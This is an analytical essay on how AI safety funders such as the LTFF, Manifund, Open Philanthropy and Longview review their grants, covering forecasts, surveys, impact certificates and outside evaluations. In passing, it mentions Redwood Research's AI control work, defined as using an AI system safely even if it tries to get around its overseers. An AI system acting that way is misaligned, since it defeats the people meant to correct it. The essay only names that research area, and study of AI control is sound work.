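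The comparison with saving children is an argument against funding speculative work on AI in general. It has little bearing on this grant, since the LTFF could not have spent its donors' money on malaria. One commenter raised a better objection, asking how a fund that expects most of its grants to fail could ever learn from its mistakes. Another commenter partly answered this by arguing that an unpopular game is an acceptable failure, because nobody can reliably predict whether a game will become popular. But a funder should usually be able to predict whether a developer will finish a game, so on this view an unfinished one suggests a problem with how the fund chose or supervised the project.

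The LTFF had some information the critic lacked. It required progress reports every six months, and another staff member believed the developer had put in the promised hours. But it had paid the whole sum without tying any of it to milestones. The same staff member said the fund would probably set concrete criteria for payment if it made a similar grant again, although agreeing on them could double the time needed to evaluate an application.

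One conspicuous failure does not show how often the fund failed. The critic chose this example because it involved a company rather than an individual, and did not publish a list of the other examples. The LTFF asked for a list so it could compare the critic's verdicts with its own progress reports. It also said it had commissioned some retrospective evaluations but was unhappy with the results.

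### Asking people what influenced them

The managers also disagreed about whether a successful game would have mattered. About 450,000 people played *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player is an AI that turns everything into paperclips, in its first 11 days. One manager knew of nobody who had started working on AI safety because of it, and considered this a reason to doubt the whole genre. The manager who had led the evaluation knew several people who had discovered ideas about AI safety through the game. That manager guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000, and that one or two people would mention it if Open Philanthropy included the game in its survey.

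Open Philanthropy has used such surveys to start with people and trace which programs influenced them. In 2020 it surveyed just over 200 people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, valuable work on humanity's long-term future, and asked what had drawn them into the field. It ran a similar survey in 2023. This approach can reveal the influence of a book, course or video even when its creators don't know who their audience was. It also lets a funder compare many programs using the same group of people.

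A survey can easily miss small influences. If a game had influenced one person in 200 across the field, a survey of 200 people would have a 37% chance (0.995 to the power of 200) of finding nobody who mentioned it. People may also forget what influenced them, or credit a program that only sped up a decision they would have made anyway. The survey also leaves out people whom a program put off. And because Open Philanthropy chose respondents whose work it considered valuable, the results show which programs influenced people it approves of, but are weaker evidence of whether those programs reduced risk.

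### Funders' reviews of their own grants

*What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025) discusses three grants from Manifund's regranting program that Manifund liked and three that it considered a poor fit. Richardson, who had recently joined Manifund, described the judgments as low-confidence.

| Recipient | From regrantors | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, a research group | $143,200 | Liked | Its first research funding |
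| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology | $37,000 | Liked | Other donors avoided the subject |
| A 2024 overview of AI safety research | $9,000 | Liked | Quick money that attracted other donors |
| Epoch AI, for a new benchmark | $200,000 | Poor fit | Secretive, and might speed up AI development |
| Center for AI Safety, for an online magazine | $250,000 | Poor fit | The regrantor ran the Center |
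| SaferAI, a policy organization | $100,000 | Poor fit | Might be growing too fast |

The review of the 2024 overview is the most informative because Richardson compares the result with what the funders had hoped for. The new edition got about half as many upvotes on LessWrong as the previous one, and the author never produced a planned version for policymakers. One regrantor who funded it was less enthusiastic about the grant than Richardson was, but Richardson would still have endorsed the grant knowing how it would turn out.

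Most criticisms of the other grants are not about results. The online magazine had existed for only two weeks, and SaferAI had received its money a few months earlier at most. Manifund's Austin Chen added that the three poor fits were not necessarily bad grants. He was concerned that large grants to established organizations don't need a regranting program, since donors can give to those organizations directly.

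Dan Hendrycks, who had directed the $250,000 to his own organization's magazine, objected to its inclusion. He suggested that Manifund look instead at his earlier grant for a benchmark of dangerous knowledge, which was similar but had had more time to produce results. In 2026 Manifund listed that $190,000 grant among its biggest successes, because the benchmark had become standard in research on making models forget hazardous information. So a type of grant that looked like a poor fit in 2025 had also produced one of Manifund's biggest successes. A rule against regrantors funding their own projects may still be wise, but Manifund would have to justify it by the conflict of interest.

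Manifund also asked Claude to rank the best of its past grants in retrospect. Manifund thought Claude did a good job, and included Claude's top five choices and eighth choice in its own list of successes. But their agreement is weak evidence that the ranking is right, because Claude and Manifund probably both gave credit to grantees who had since become well known. It would be more useful to have a model search for failures and for grantees with no public results, which a fundraising list leaves out, and then have a person check what it found.

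Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* covers failures as well as successes. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, ran two rounds of grants in 2021 and 2024, totaling about $3 million, for projects ranging from AI policy to deworming drugs. In 2025 he published 73 entries on how the projects were going. Most rely on what the grantees told him. For at least 17 he had received no new reply, and some of his requests had gone to spam folders.

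Even a well-documented result can be hard to classify. One grant supported a campaign for approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like, in Seattle's primaries. The city council put a rival proposal for ranked voting on the same ballot, apparently hoping that neither would pass, and the rival narrowly won. Alexander asks whether this counts as a success and doesn't know whether the new system is better. Later in the same post, he lists it among his grantees' accomplishments.

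Alexander was most impressed by lobbying groups. He believes that one of them, Good Ancestors, made the Australian government take AI risk more seriously, and that this repays much of the cost of the whole program. But he worries that lobbyists are simply better than scientists at sounding successful. The same problem affects another of his lessons, that applicants who wrote well tended to do well, because good writers will seem to have achieved more when a reviewer relies on written updates.

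He also tried to estimate the program's value. Startups that began with his grants were worth about $50 million, and an early investor might have owned 5% of them, or $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants went to would-be startups, so if the charitable projects did equally well, they would be "worth" another $10 million. Alexander treats this only as a sanity check, and it deserves no more weight than that, because it assumes that the charitable projects did as well as the startups, which is what a review is supposed to test. The estimate also depends heavily on one large success, as Manifund's argument about Timaeus does.

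Reviews can reveal faults in how a funder works even when they can't show whether its grants made AI safer. In 2023 several of Manifund's regrantors left much of their budgets unspent until the last weeks of the year and then rushed to use them. Manifund reasoned that the best opportunities were unlikely to have all appeared in December, so the regrantors had probably missed better ones or made some grants later than they should have. The rush also put Manifund over budget, so it had to turn down two grants it would normally have approved.

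### How many grants a review needs

Under hits-based giving, a small review will probably miss the grants that matter most. If one grant in fifty is a hit, a review of 23 grants has about a 63% chance (0.98²³) of including none. A review would have to cover 149 grants to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Sempere's categories would also have made a hit hard to notice, because "more successful than expected" could describe either a video channel that grew fivefold or a discovery that changed the whole field. Even a very rough estimate of the size of each grant's effect would have made it easier to judge whether the successes made up for the failures.

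A small review can measure how often grantees deliver better than it can measure the hit rate. If Sempere's 23 grants are treated as a random sample of similar ones, the 48% success rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 67%. With 100 grants, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points. The hit rate would remain uncertain even if a review covered all 820 of the LTFF's grants. If one grant in fifty were a hit, the expected number of hits would be about 16, but luck could easily make it 8 or 24, so the review could only place the hit rate between roughly 1% and 3%.

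A reviewer could still learn from all 820 grants by spending half an hour on each, which would take 410 hours, or about ten weeks of full-time work. The reviewer could then closely study the 20 most impressive results, along with a random sample of the rest to look for hidden successes and harm. In the argument over the video game, one commenter suggested that funds spend 2% of their grant money on outside evaluation. For the LTFF, that would have come to about $700,000, or roughly $850 per grant, which is plenty to pay for this kind of review.

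Larger samples of grants don't help reviewers judge decisions unless grantmakers record what they expect. People who know how something turned out tend to think they could have predicted it, a mistake psychologists call hindsight bias. Alexander, for instance, funded a group developing open-source vaccines. The group mostly faded away after the COVID-19 pandemic, and he now thinks he should have predicted this. He may be right, but a forecast from 2021 would show what he believed at the time.

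Written forecasts would also address the complaint that a hits-based funder can excuse any failure. If the LTFF's manager had given the video game a 30% chance of being released, its failure to appear would be unsurprising, and critics could ask whether a 30% chance was worth $100,000. If the manager had said 80%, a single failure would still prove little. But if managers gave 20 projects an 80% chance of completion and only ten were completed, they could hardly blame luck, since the chance of ten or fewer would be about 0.3% if the forecasts were right.

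EA Funds also expects most grants from the new Transformative AI Fund to achieve little or nothing. The fund plans to publish quarterly reports that break down its grants by area, size and assessed impact. The totals will include grants kept out of its public database, so the fund can protect individuals without hiding its failures. The reports would be more useful if they also compared results with the fund's predictions.

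Reviews of finished grants also can't show what a funder should have supported but didn't. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) asked which grants had done the most harm in 2022, when a fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave many people money to distribute. Chen replied that the major errors were ones of omission. To find these, a funder would have to follow up on rejected applicants and look for people with good projects who never applied.

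### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy promised $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, including a chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, rather than from the research the money would fund.

Much of what followed is public. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. Some senior OpenAI staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Karnofsky gave up his board seat the same year. ChatGPT came out in 2022 and intensified competition between AI companies. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included the former Open Philanthropy researcher Helen Toner, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within a week.

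Informed people still disagree about whether the grant did good. Critics say it gave money and respectability to a company that sped up a dangerous race, and helped that company hire people who cared about safety. Defenders say that others would have built powerful AI anyway, that a board seat was worth having, and that OpenAI's safety researchers did important early work there. The size of the grant doesn't resolve the disagreement. Open Philanthropy provided nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million donated to OpenAI's nonprofit, but Microsoft's first investment was more than 30 times as large as the grant. And Manifund expects OpenAI's foundation to be one of the largest funders of AI safety in 2026.

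Most grants are hard to review because too little has happened or too little is public. This grant has been followed by nine years of well-documented events, and reviewers mainly disagree about strategy. They can all have the facts right and still reach opposite conclusions. Someone who thinks the world is safer when cautious people help run leading AI companies may call the grant a success, while someone who thinks those companies should never have grown so fast will call it a disaster.

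A reviewer can more easily judge whether the decision was sound. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. These ties gave Open Philanthropy unusually good information about OpenAI but made it harder to assess the laboratory independently. That was a reason to get a second opinion from someone without such ties, however the grant turned out. A reviewer could also ask how likely Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI was to become a commercial company, and what its representative on OpenAI's board could have done about it.

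### Paying for results afterwards

Impact certificates tie payment to a retrospective review. An investor funds a project early in return for a share of any prize it later wins. Once the work is finished, a "retroactive funder" decides how valuable it was and pays accordingly. The funder doesn't need to predict which projects will succeed, because investors take the risk that a project fails.

Suppose an investor pays the two researchers $30,000 for 60% of their project, and a funder will pay a $100,000 prize if the tool turns out to be useful. The investor would receive $60,000 from a success and nothing from a failure, so the investment breaks even on average when the chance of success is 50%. If the investor knows the researchers well and thinks their chance is 70%, the investment looks profitable. The prize therefore rewards people for finding projects that funders have overlooked.

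But the funder still has to judge whether the work mattered, and certificates add no evidence about that. They can also encourage harmful projects. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 50% chance of doing 200 units of harm. On average, it does 50 units of net harm. Investors may still profit from backing it if the prize pays for the good and nobody charges them for the harm. A retroactive funder could refuse to reward projects that were too risky at the outset, but it would then have to judge the original decision as well as the result.

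Manifund's founders set it up to make such markets work, according to *What happened to impact markets*. The first trial ran from January to October 2023 and distributed $30,000 in prizes to 20 forecasting projects, with Alexander as the judge. Manifund rated the trial 7 out of 10. Every step worked, from investment to payment, but the projects seemed slightly worse than those in Alexander's ordinary grant program. Manifund wasn't sure whether the certificates, the small prizes or the narrow subject caused the difference.

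A second trial let entrants in Open Philanthropy's $225,000 essay contest on AI sell shares in their possible winnings. Most entrants Manifund approached declined, including all the eventual winners, and the trial included only five essays. Manifund rated it 2 out of 10. It had approached Open Philanthropy too late to make the contest an official partnership, and the entrants had already finished their essays, so investment could no longer help them do the work.

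In 2023, Manifund's certificates brought projects $45,000, compared with $2.01 million from its ordinary grants. Manifund found retroactive funders the hardest participants to recruit, because most donors want to pay for future work. Investors did less to find and help good projects than Manifund had hoped, perhaps because the sums were small. For a larger market in 2024, Manifund got five funders, including SFF and the LTFF, to agree to award prizes in 2025.

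## Outside reviews of research organizations and funds

An outside review is an assessment by someone who neither made the grants nor works for the organization under review. Outside reviewers are more independent than a funder's own staff because they have no past decision to defend. They can read the paper on the deception detector and run the software, but they usually can't see the application, the references or the funder's notes on why it paid for the project.

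Outside reviewers can examine what an organization produced and how good it was, or they can examine how a funder finds applicants, whom it consults, what it writes down and how it decides. They can study a funder's process within days, without waiting for any project to finish, but they then have to assume that good procedures lead to good grants.

### Four approaches to reviewing research organizations

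From 2016 to 2021, a pseudonymous writer called Larks published an annual survey for donors, in most years under the title *AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*. Larks likened this work to a securities analyst's. Each December, Larks sorted the year's AI safety research by organization and compared each organization's output with its budget. Larks also compared financial reserves with planned spending. An organization with $3 million in reserve and an annual budget of $2 million could last 18 months without new donations, so it needed money less urgently than one with three months left.

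Sempere's *Shallow Evaluations of Longtermist Organizations* (2021) examined whether the impact of such groups could be quantified. For each organization, Sempere listed the questions an estimate would have to answer, and answered some of them. Sempere did not rank the organizations, because that would have required answering the remaining questions and converting very different kinds of work into a common unit.

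In 2023, an anonymous group calling itself Omega published on the EA Forum critiques of Redwood Research and the London company Conjecture. The group included two technical AI safety researchers and said signing the critiques would be professionally unwise. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* is a guide for donors that draws heavily on the applications Mowshowitz read as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

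| Reviewer | Main evidence | Main question | Form of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larks | Papers, budgets and reserves | How much good research did the money buy? | A personal decision about where to donate |
| Sempere | Mostly public information | What would we need to know to estimate impact? | Open questions and rough judgments |
| Omega | Published research and knowledge of the community | What is wrong with this organization? | A list of criticisms and suggestions |
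| Mowshowitz | Funding applications and personal knowledge | Where could another donor do good? | A list of favored groups, with a confidence level for each |

These methods miss different things. Larks's method favors organizations that publish, so it suits a university group better than one that advises officials in private. Omega chose organizations with large budgets and looked for faults, while Mowshowitz mostly lists groups he considers worth supporting. If Mowshowitz leaves out an organization, readers can't tell whether he thinks it is bad, doesn't know it well or thinks it already has enough money. An organization could therefore do well in one review and badly in another without either reviewer being wrong.

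In later editions, Larks wrote the final donation decision in a simple letter-substitution cipher so that readers could reach their own conclusions before decoding it. If they did, their donations would reflect several people's judgments instead of copying one reviewer's choice.

### How the verdicts on Redwood and MIRI held up

Omega argued that Redwood had produced too little research for the roughly $21 million it had received, nearly all from Open Philanthropy. The group also thought Redwood had too few senior machine learning researchers, and criticized its working culture. Omega pointed out that one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives sat on Redwood's board, which made an outside opinion more valuable. Redwood's leaders accepted some criticisms and disputed others. Redwood had reported in 2022 that its first large project, an attempt to train a language model never to write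 about people getting hurt, had fallen well short of its goal.

In December 2023, eight months after the critique, Redwood published a paper on AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to get around its overseers. Other researchers took up the idea, and by 2026 OpenAI was bringing Redwood in to help investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Omega's complaint about Redwood's early output was largely fair, but a donor who had used it to predict Redwood's later output would have missed the chance to fund its most influential work.

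Omega questioned Conjecture's research quality, rapid growth and dealings with policymakers. Conjecture disputed the critique, and Omega published its reply. Readers could check the criticism of the research by reading it, but they had to trust anonymous critics for much of the rest. Anonymity probably made Omega's critiques franker, since researchers in a small field may later need a job or a grant from the people they criticize, but it also hid any grudges or rival interests.

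Larks had donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for years, considering its research groundbreaking and hard to replace. In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private by default. A month later, Larks declined to donate, mainly because donors could no longer see enough of the work to judge it, but also because MIRI already had a large budget and ample reserves. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, recommended $7.7 million for MIRI over two years in April 2020, its largest grant to the institute. That December, MIRI announced that the private research had gone less well than it had hoped and that it was looking for a new strategy.

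Larks's caution looks good in hindsight, but Larks had said only that outsiders had no way to tell whether the research would succeed, not that it would fail. For a hits-based funder like Open Philanthropy, one failure is also weak evidence of a mistake.

In January 2024, MIRI said it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Mowshowitz's 2025 guide recommends MIRI with high confidence, mainly for this advocacy. So Larks and Mowshowitz both thought highly of MIRI, but for different activities. A donor can't combine their opinions into a single track record, because skill at mathematics is little evidence that an organization can persuade politicians.

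### Giving What We Can's reviews of two funds

People who donate through a fund need to know whether its grantmakers choose well. By its own account, Giving What We Can used to rely on grantmakers partly because of their public reputation. In 2023 it began reviewing them. It spent an average of ten researcher-days on each organization, much of it on planning and correspondence. Two of the five reviews it completed that year covered funds that supported AI safety: the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund.

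The reviewers were not fully independent. Giving What We Can had initiated the Emerging Challenges Fund in 2022, asked Longview to run it, and written its public grant reports. It stopped writing the reports partway through the review. Giving What We Can, Longview, and EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, also belonged to the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, prominently disclosed the conflicts over Longview's fund. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a review, but a reviewer who helped create a fund still has a reason to hope it is good.

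The reviewers also had limited access to Longview's reasoning. They saw nearly all of it for several of the fund's grants. For the others, they saw only what Longview had told donors, which usually left out some considerations. They also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six other Longview grants or investigations, with some details removed for confidentiality. Only one of the cases they saw was a project Longview had considered thoroughly but not funded. This is a serious gap, because a grantmaker's skill lies in choosing between projects.

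The reviewers had a very positive impression of Longview's process. Longview had a larger network of advisers than they expected, asked whether other funders would pay, wrote down the case against a grant, and ranked its options. But the quality of its records varied. At least one grant file barely discussed how much money to give, and forecasts were optional. Longview had neither a standard measure of a grant's benefit nor a fixed threshold for funding. It persuaded the reviewers that this was reasonable for a funder making few grants, since its staff could compare the grants directly.

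The reviewers also examined Longview's other grantmaking and how well it coordinated with other funders, because many of the fund's grants went to projects that somebody else would otherwise have funded. If a donor's $1,000 replaces $1,000 from one of Longview's wealthy clients, the donation's real effect is whatever the client funds next. The reviewers found plenty of indirect evidence of coordination but did not check any example in detail.

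The comparison with the LTFF found these differences:

| | LTFF | Emerging Challenges Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Usual recipients | Individuals and small or new projects | Larger organizations |
| Share of grants related to AI risk | Higher | Lower |
| Time spent on each grant | Less | More |
| Chance that others would have paid | Lower | Higher |
| Room to improve its process | More | Less |

Townsend found no clear, justifiable reason to prefer one fund over the other for a donor's next dollar. Giving What We Can recommended both and planned to split the money in its Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them.

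The reviewers had so little evidence that they could hardly have reached any other conclusion, so their finding is not evidence that the two funds were equally good. Splitting money equally is sensible when it is unclear which fund is better, but it could do much less good than choosing the better one. If one fund did twice as much good per dollar as the other, an equal split would do 25% less good than giving all the money to the better fund. A longer review might have avoided that loss, but only if the extra time had revealed which fund was better.

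### From good process to good grants

Giving What We Can treated Longview's process as a reason for optimism about its grants. When comparing the two funds, Townsend judged the process behind Longview's fund, the ECF, to be better, but added that "we don’t think this implies the ECF makes more cost-effective grants." These positions are compatible if a sound process helps rule out careless funders but doesn't help rank the rest.

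A good process should reassure a donor less if many ineffective funds have one too. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that a fund's grants are effective. If 90% of effective funds and 30% of ineffective ones have good processes, learning that the fund has a good process should raise the donor's estimate to 75%. If the figures are 90% and 80%, the estimate should rise only to 53%. Nobody knows which figures are closer to the truth for AI safety, because finding out would require knowing which funds had been effective.

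Some procedures prevent particular mistakes. Calling references can expose an applicant who misleads people, and calling other funders can prevent a situation where two funders each wait for the other to pay. But procedures can't settle disagreements about strategy, such as the one over Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI.

The reviewers recognized this limit when they studied one of the Emerging Challenges Fund's technical grants. They found no significant missing considerations or faulty inferences. But they did not know the technical area, so they had to rely on Longview and its advisers for most of the key premises. They could check whether Longview's conclusion followed from those premises, but not whether the premises were true.

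The reviewers were able to check the results of one older grant, whose recipient they knew well. Longview had made forecasts about the recipient but had not assessed them comprehensively, so the reviewers compared the forecasts with public information. The recipient had done at least as well as Longview expected. This is better evidence than a well-written grant file, though a single success is weak evidence. The check was possible only because Longview had written down specific predictions. Longview told the reviewers that it now checks its forecasts only when it renews a grant, which leaves out many of the projects it has stopped supporting.

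Access to private files also changed what the reviewers could conclude about the quality of Longview's reasoning. Longview's internal documents nearly always discussed possible harms or the case against a grant. The public reports left this out, so an outsider who read only those might have thought Longview ignored the downsides. Giving What We Can, which wrote the public reports, accepted much of the blame.

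Reviewers can test much more in global health. Giving What We Can (2025) reviewed the Happier Lives Institute, which recommends charities by how much they improve people's wellbeing. The reviewers recalculated the institute's estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, using assumptions from one of the institute's more recent evaluations. The foundation's estimated cost-effectiveness rose to roughly the level of the institute's top recommendations. The institute agreed that its assumptions should be consistent, but thought it was too early to conclude that bed nets improve wellbeing that much. The reviewers decided not to rely on the institute's recommendations yet. They could find this problem without running a trial because the institute had published its calculations. Reviewers can't check a fund this way if it relies on qualitative judgments, because they have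 no similar calculations to redo.

Giving What We Can accepts that its recommendations are less certain in fields where evaluation is less developed. Donors may miss this if they see only that a catastrophic-risk fund and GiveWell are both on the recommended list. The reviewers examined only two catastrophic-risk funds and recommended both, partly because they knew of no clearly better alternative. They had also dropped an earlier standard that evaluators should reliably find the most cost-effective opportunities, after outside readers objected that no evaluator could claim to meet it.

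Before the results came out, one reader of the 2023 announcement had expected the project to rubber-stamp organizations linked to effective altruism, but changed their mind after reading it. There is good reason to agree, because Giving What We Can declined to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal welfare charities. Animal Charity Evaluators then adjusted its grants program, which passed a year later, according to its comment on *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators*. A review of process can therefore improve a funder's procedures, although here the same reviewer set the standard and decided whether the funder had met it.

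### One evaluator out of eight

Neither AI safety fund had a second review. Giving What We Can named both among its next priorities in late 2025, but by August 2026 both were closing. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reported that it had approached eight potential evaluators working on catastrophic risks, and that only one, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, was available and ready. Giving What We Can aimed to have results by December, but none appeared to be public by December 5, 2026, and its *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* still described the fund as unevaluated. Giving What We Can therefore has no current recommendation for an AI safety fund, and the only review in progress is of a fund that works on nuclear weapons.

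There are innocent explanations for the low number. The Transformative AI Fund was too new to review, though it has agreed to a later one. Other funders may be hiring staff or handling much larger budgets, and a review takes up their time as well as the reviewer's. Animal Charity Evaluators said the 2023 review coincided with its busiest period and had demanding deadlines. Funders may also hold confidential information about grantees that they can't easily share. Some of the delay may be due to Giving What We Can. In 2023 it planned to look at Founders Pledge's catastrophic-risk fund the following year, but it still had not evaluated the fund in 2026.

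The explanation more critical of funders is that they have little to gain from a review. Since 2022 the Emerging Challenges Fund has granted more than $3.5 million and received donations from more than 2,000 people, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*. Its grants total about 1% of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026 alone. A funder with a few rich backers doesn't need small donors' money, and those backers can ask their own questions in private. Even a fund that wants small donations loses little by delaying a review, because Giving What We Can still lists several unevaluated funds on its platform as promising alternatives. A fund that suspects its records are poor has another reason to delay.

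The innocent explanations probably account for much of the shortfall, since a fund with no finished grants has little to review. But Giving What We Can has not published the full list of funds it approached or their reasons for not taking part, so outsiders can't tell which funds were too new and which preferred not to be examined. It could publish the list and the reasons with the funds' permission, or report without names how many were too new, too busy or unwilling. The 2027 round will also help, because funds that were only busy in 2026 should be ready to take part.

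Most donations that the Risks and Resilience Fund receives from October 2026 onward will stay in the fund until the 2027 reviews are finished. If no evaluator passes, Giving What We Can expects its own researchers to consult experts and choose projects directly. In 2023, it listed its researchers' limited expertise in catastrophic risk among the weaknesses of its reviews.

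## What funders changed after evaluating their own work

An evaluation can improve a funder's grants only if somebody acts on it. Learning from a grant takes four steps: the funder records what it expects, compares the result with that expectation, changes a later decision because of the comparison, and makes better grants as a result. For the deception detector, a funder might record a 60% chance that an AI company will use the tool within three years. If no company does, the funder might refuse to fund another such tool until a company has agreed to test it. The funder completes the last step if companies then use more of the tools it pays for than they would have without this requirement, although this still wouldn't prove that anyone is safer.

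Funders also change course because they lose money, staff leave or AI advances. Those changes may be wise, but they don't show that a funder learned anything from its grants.

GiveWell has documented more of these steps than any AI safety funder. In 2023 it searched for errors in its own analysis of its four top charities, and found 4 mistakes and 10 areas that needed more work. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (Clark, 2025) reports that GiveWell thought these issues could lead it to make $5 million to $40 million of grants in 2024 that it wouldn't otherwise have made, and to drop a similar amount that it would have made. Each range is about 1.5% to 12% of the $325 million total. In December 2025 GiveWell published a report on how its grants had actually changed. Judging whether the new grants were better depends on its cost-effectiveness estimates, but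 those at least draw on trials.

### Forecast feedback at Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy's forecasts cover the first two steps, because staff record predictions and later score them for accuracy. Prieto says the purpose is to learn. When a reader asked in 2022 how the forecasts affected decisions, the analyst who had scored them wasn't sure, and guessed that decision-makers treated them as one piece of evidence among several. The public evidence therefore shows that forecasts are compared with outcomes, but not that the comparison changes decisions. Accuracy was also found not to be improving over time, which suggests that the feedback had done little to make later forecasts better.

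The feedback may have had little to correct. A further check of the 2022 data found that investigators were mildly overconfident. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the stated probability, the share of predictions that came true rose by between 7.7 and 10 points. If their 50% forecasts were about right, the middle of that range implies that they should have said 85% when they said 90%. This correction would rarely change a decision about a grant. The same reader suggested that some investigators might inflate their forecasts to persuade colleagues to approve a grant. If so, the scores would partly reflect these attempts at persuasion, and investigators would learn less from them.

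In its review of 2022, Open Philanthropy also compared the year with goals it had set 12 months earlier, but the achievements it highlighted were mostly money recommended, people hired and programs launched. Open Philanthropy said on a page about its forecasting work that it would publish insights from its internal forecasts only occasionally, so outsiders may never find out whether the feedback started to work after 2022.

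### Lessons in the annual reviews

Alexander Berger, the chief executive of what is now Coefficient Giving, has publicly described several mistakes and changes of direction. The table draws on his *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) and *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), and on Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter.

| Change | Main cause Berger gave | Learning steps the public can see |
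|---|---|---|
| Planned to double spending on catastrophic risks | FTX's collapse and advances in AI | None, since the cause was money and events |
| Hired more grantmakers for catastrophic risks | Grants grew more than sevenfold from 2019 to 2022, program staff only twofold | Comparison and changed decision, about staffing |
| Asked for the sale of Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford | A higher standard for grants after FTX's collapse | Expectation, comparison and changed decision |
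| Became warier of grants that look extravagant | Public criticism of the Abbey | Changed decision |
| More than tripled technical AI safety grants in 2025 | Better AI models made experiments more useful | Changed decision, mostly because of events |
| Planned more work on starting new organizations | Some of its best past grants had done this | Changed decision |
| Considered rebuilding its AI research team | Senior researchers left in 2025 | None, since the cause was staff |

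The planned increase in spending came from a calculation about other funders, which did not require evaluating any finished grants. Open Philanthropy assumes by default that the returns to funding a field are logarithmic, so halving the field's total funding doubles the value of the next dollar. It had expected FTX's charitable fund to give away tens of billions of dollars eventually, a forecast that Berger calls very wrong in hindsight. FTX's collapse cut the expected funding for catastrophic risks by more than half, which made the remaining opportunities look more than twice as valuable.

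Wytham Abbey comes closer to the full process. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the building so that people working on catastrophic risks could hold workshops and conferences there. It agreed in advance with the owner, Effective Ventures, that it would ask for a sale if the venue wasn't cost-effective enough, and it later did so. People had used the building, but Open Philanthropy's standard had risen. Berger doesn't consider that alone a mistake. He argues that if all of a funder's grants still look good after its expected funding halves, it wasn't spending aggressively enough before. He does regret not objecting to the original purchase, because he didn't foresee that critics would mock an "effective altruist castle" and that this would hurt people who had nothing to do with it. He learned this from the result of a grant, but outsiders can't see which purchases Open Philanthropy has turned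 down because of it.

Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, a pace Berger later judged too slow. It moved slowly partly because it had trouble hiring senior staff, including a failed search for an outside expert to lead the work, and partly because it was disappointed with the results of earlier technical grants. Open Philanthropy therefore seems to have acted on what it thought its grants had achieved, but Berger now believes it was too slow to notice that AI progress was raising the value of new research.

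Other funders can make the same mistake, because reviews cover past grants and the technology changes quickly. If the value of a dollar of safety research doubled every two years, a careful review of grants made four years ago would understate the value of similar grants today by a factor of four. A funder can reduce this error by asking why the old grants disappointed. Better models remove the problem if the available models were too weak to show the behavior researchers wanted to study, but they probably won't help if the researchers failed because nobody supervised them.

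Open Philanthropy responded by building a new team and inviting proposals. According to Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter, it made more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025, worth $157 million in total, compared with $46 million the year before, and it changed its approval process to move faster. Nobody has shown that the extra $111 million bought good research. Berger wrote in 2025 that it remained to be seen how the expansion would turn out.

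Open Philanthropy also reported similar mistakes in successive years. In March 2024 Berger regretted hiring too slowly for work on catastrophic risks and taking too long to start serious work on lead poisoning, where each decision to wait for more information had seemed reasonable. A year later he reported similar delays in technical AI safety and in protecting AI models from theft, which nobody at Open Philanthropy was clearly responsible for. This suggests that writing down a mistake doesn't quickly correct it, but some of the delay predated the first review, so it doesn't prove that staff ignored the lesson.

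Not every surprise led to a clear change. Berger had not predicted how strongly opponents would organize against AI safety regulation in 2024. He wondered whether advocates had overstepped, since the original version of a California bill seems to have mobilized some influential critics, but he didn't set a rule for future policy grants. In 2026 he admitted that he had half expected AI progress to slow down in each of the last few years, and that people who expected powerful AI soon had predicted better than he had. Coefficient's leaders now pay more attention to the possibility of powerful AI soon, and a team is preparing for it. Berger's expectation of a slowdown was implicit, and he might have noticed sooner that he kept making the same mistake if he had written down a probability each January.

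Berger argues for starting new organizations by citing Coefficient's successes. He writes that many of its best grants required someone to recruit a founder or build an organization first, and that many of its most important grantees did not look promising at the start. But his letter doesn't include a count of similar attempts that failed, so outsiders can't tell whether Coefficient found a reliable strategy or is remembering only the attempts that worked.

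### What the LTFF's managers would not repeat

Two managers at the Long-Term Future Fund said in 2024 that they would probably not repeat a $100,000 grant for a video game. In the discussion under *Review of Past Grants*, the manager who had led the evaluation said that the developer had produced too little and that money had become scarcer. Only the first reason is a lesson from the grant, and nobody knows whether it alone would have changed the manager's mind.

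The other manager concluded more generally that progress reports on speculative advocacy projects had rarely shown success, and now saw better opportunities elsewhere in AI safety. This manager changed a decision after comparing results with hopes, but the evidence was thin because the fund had made few grants of this kind. The fund also published no forecast of what the game's developer would finish.

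LTFF grant agreements often allowed the fund to recover money after unsatisfactory progress, but this manager was nervous about doing so unless both sides had defined satisfactory progress in advance. By then, the fund had started to change its practice and was discussing concrete criteria with several applicants.

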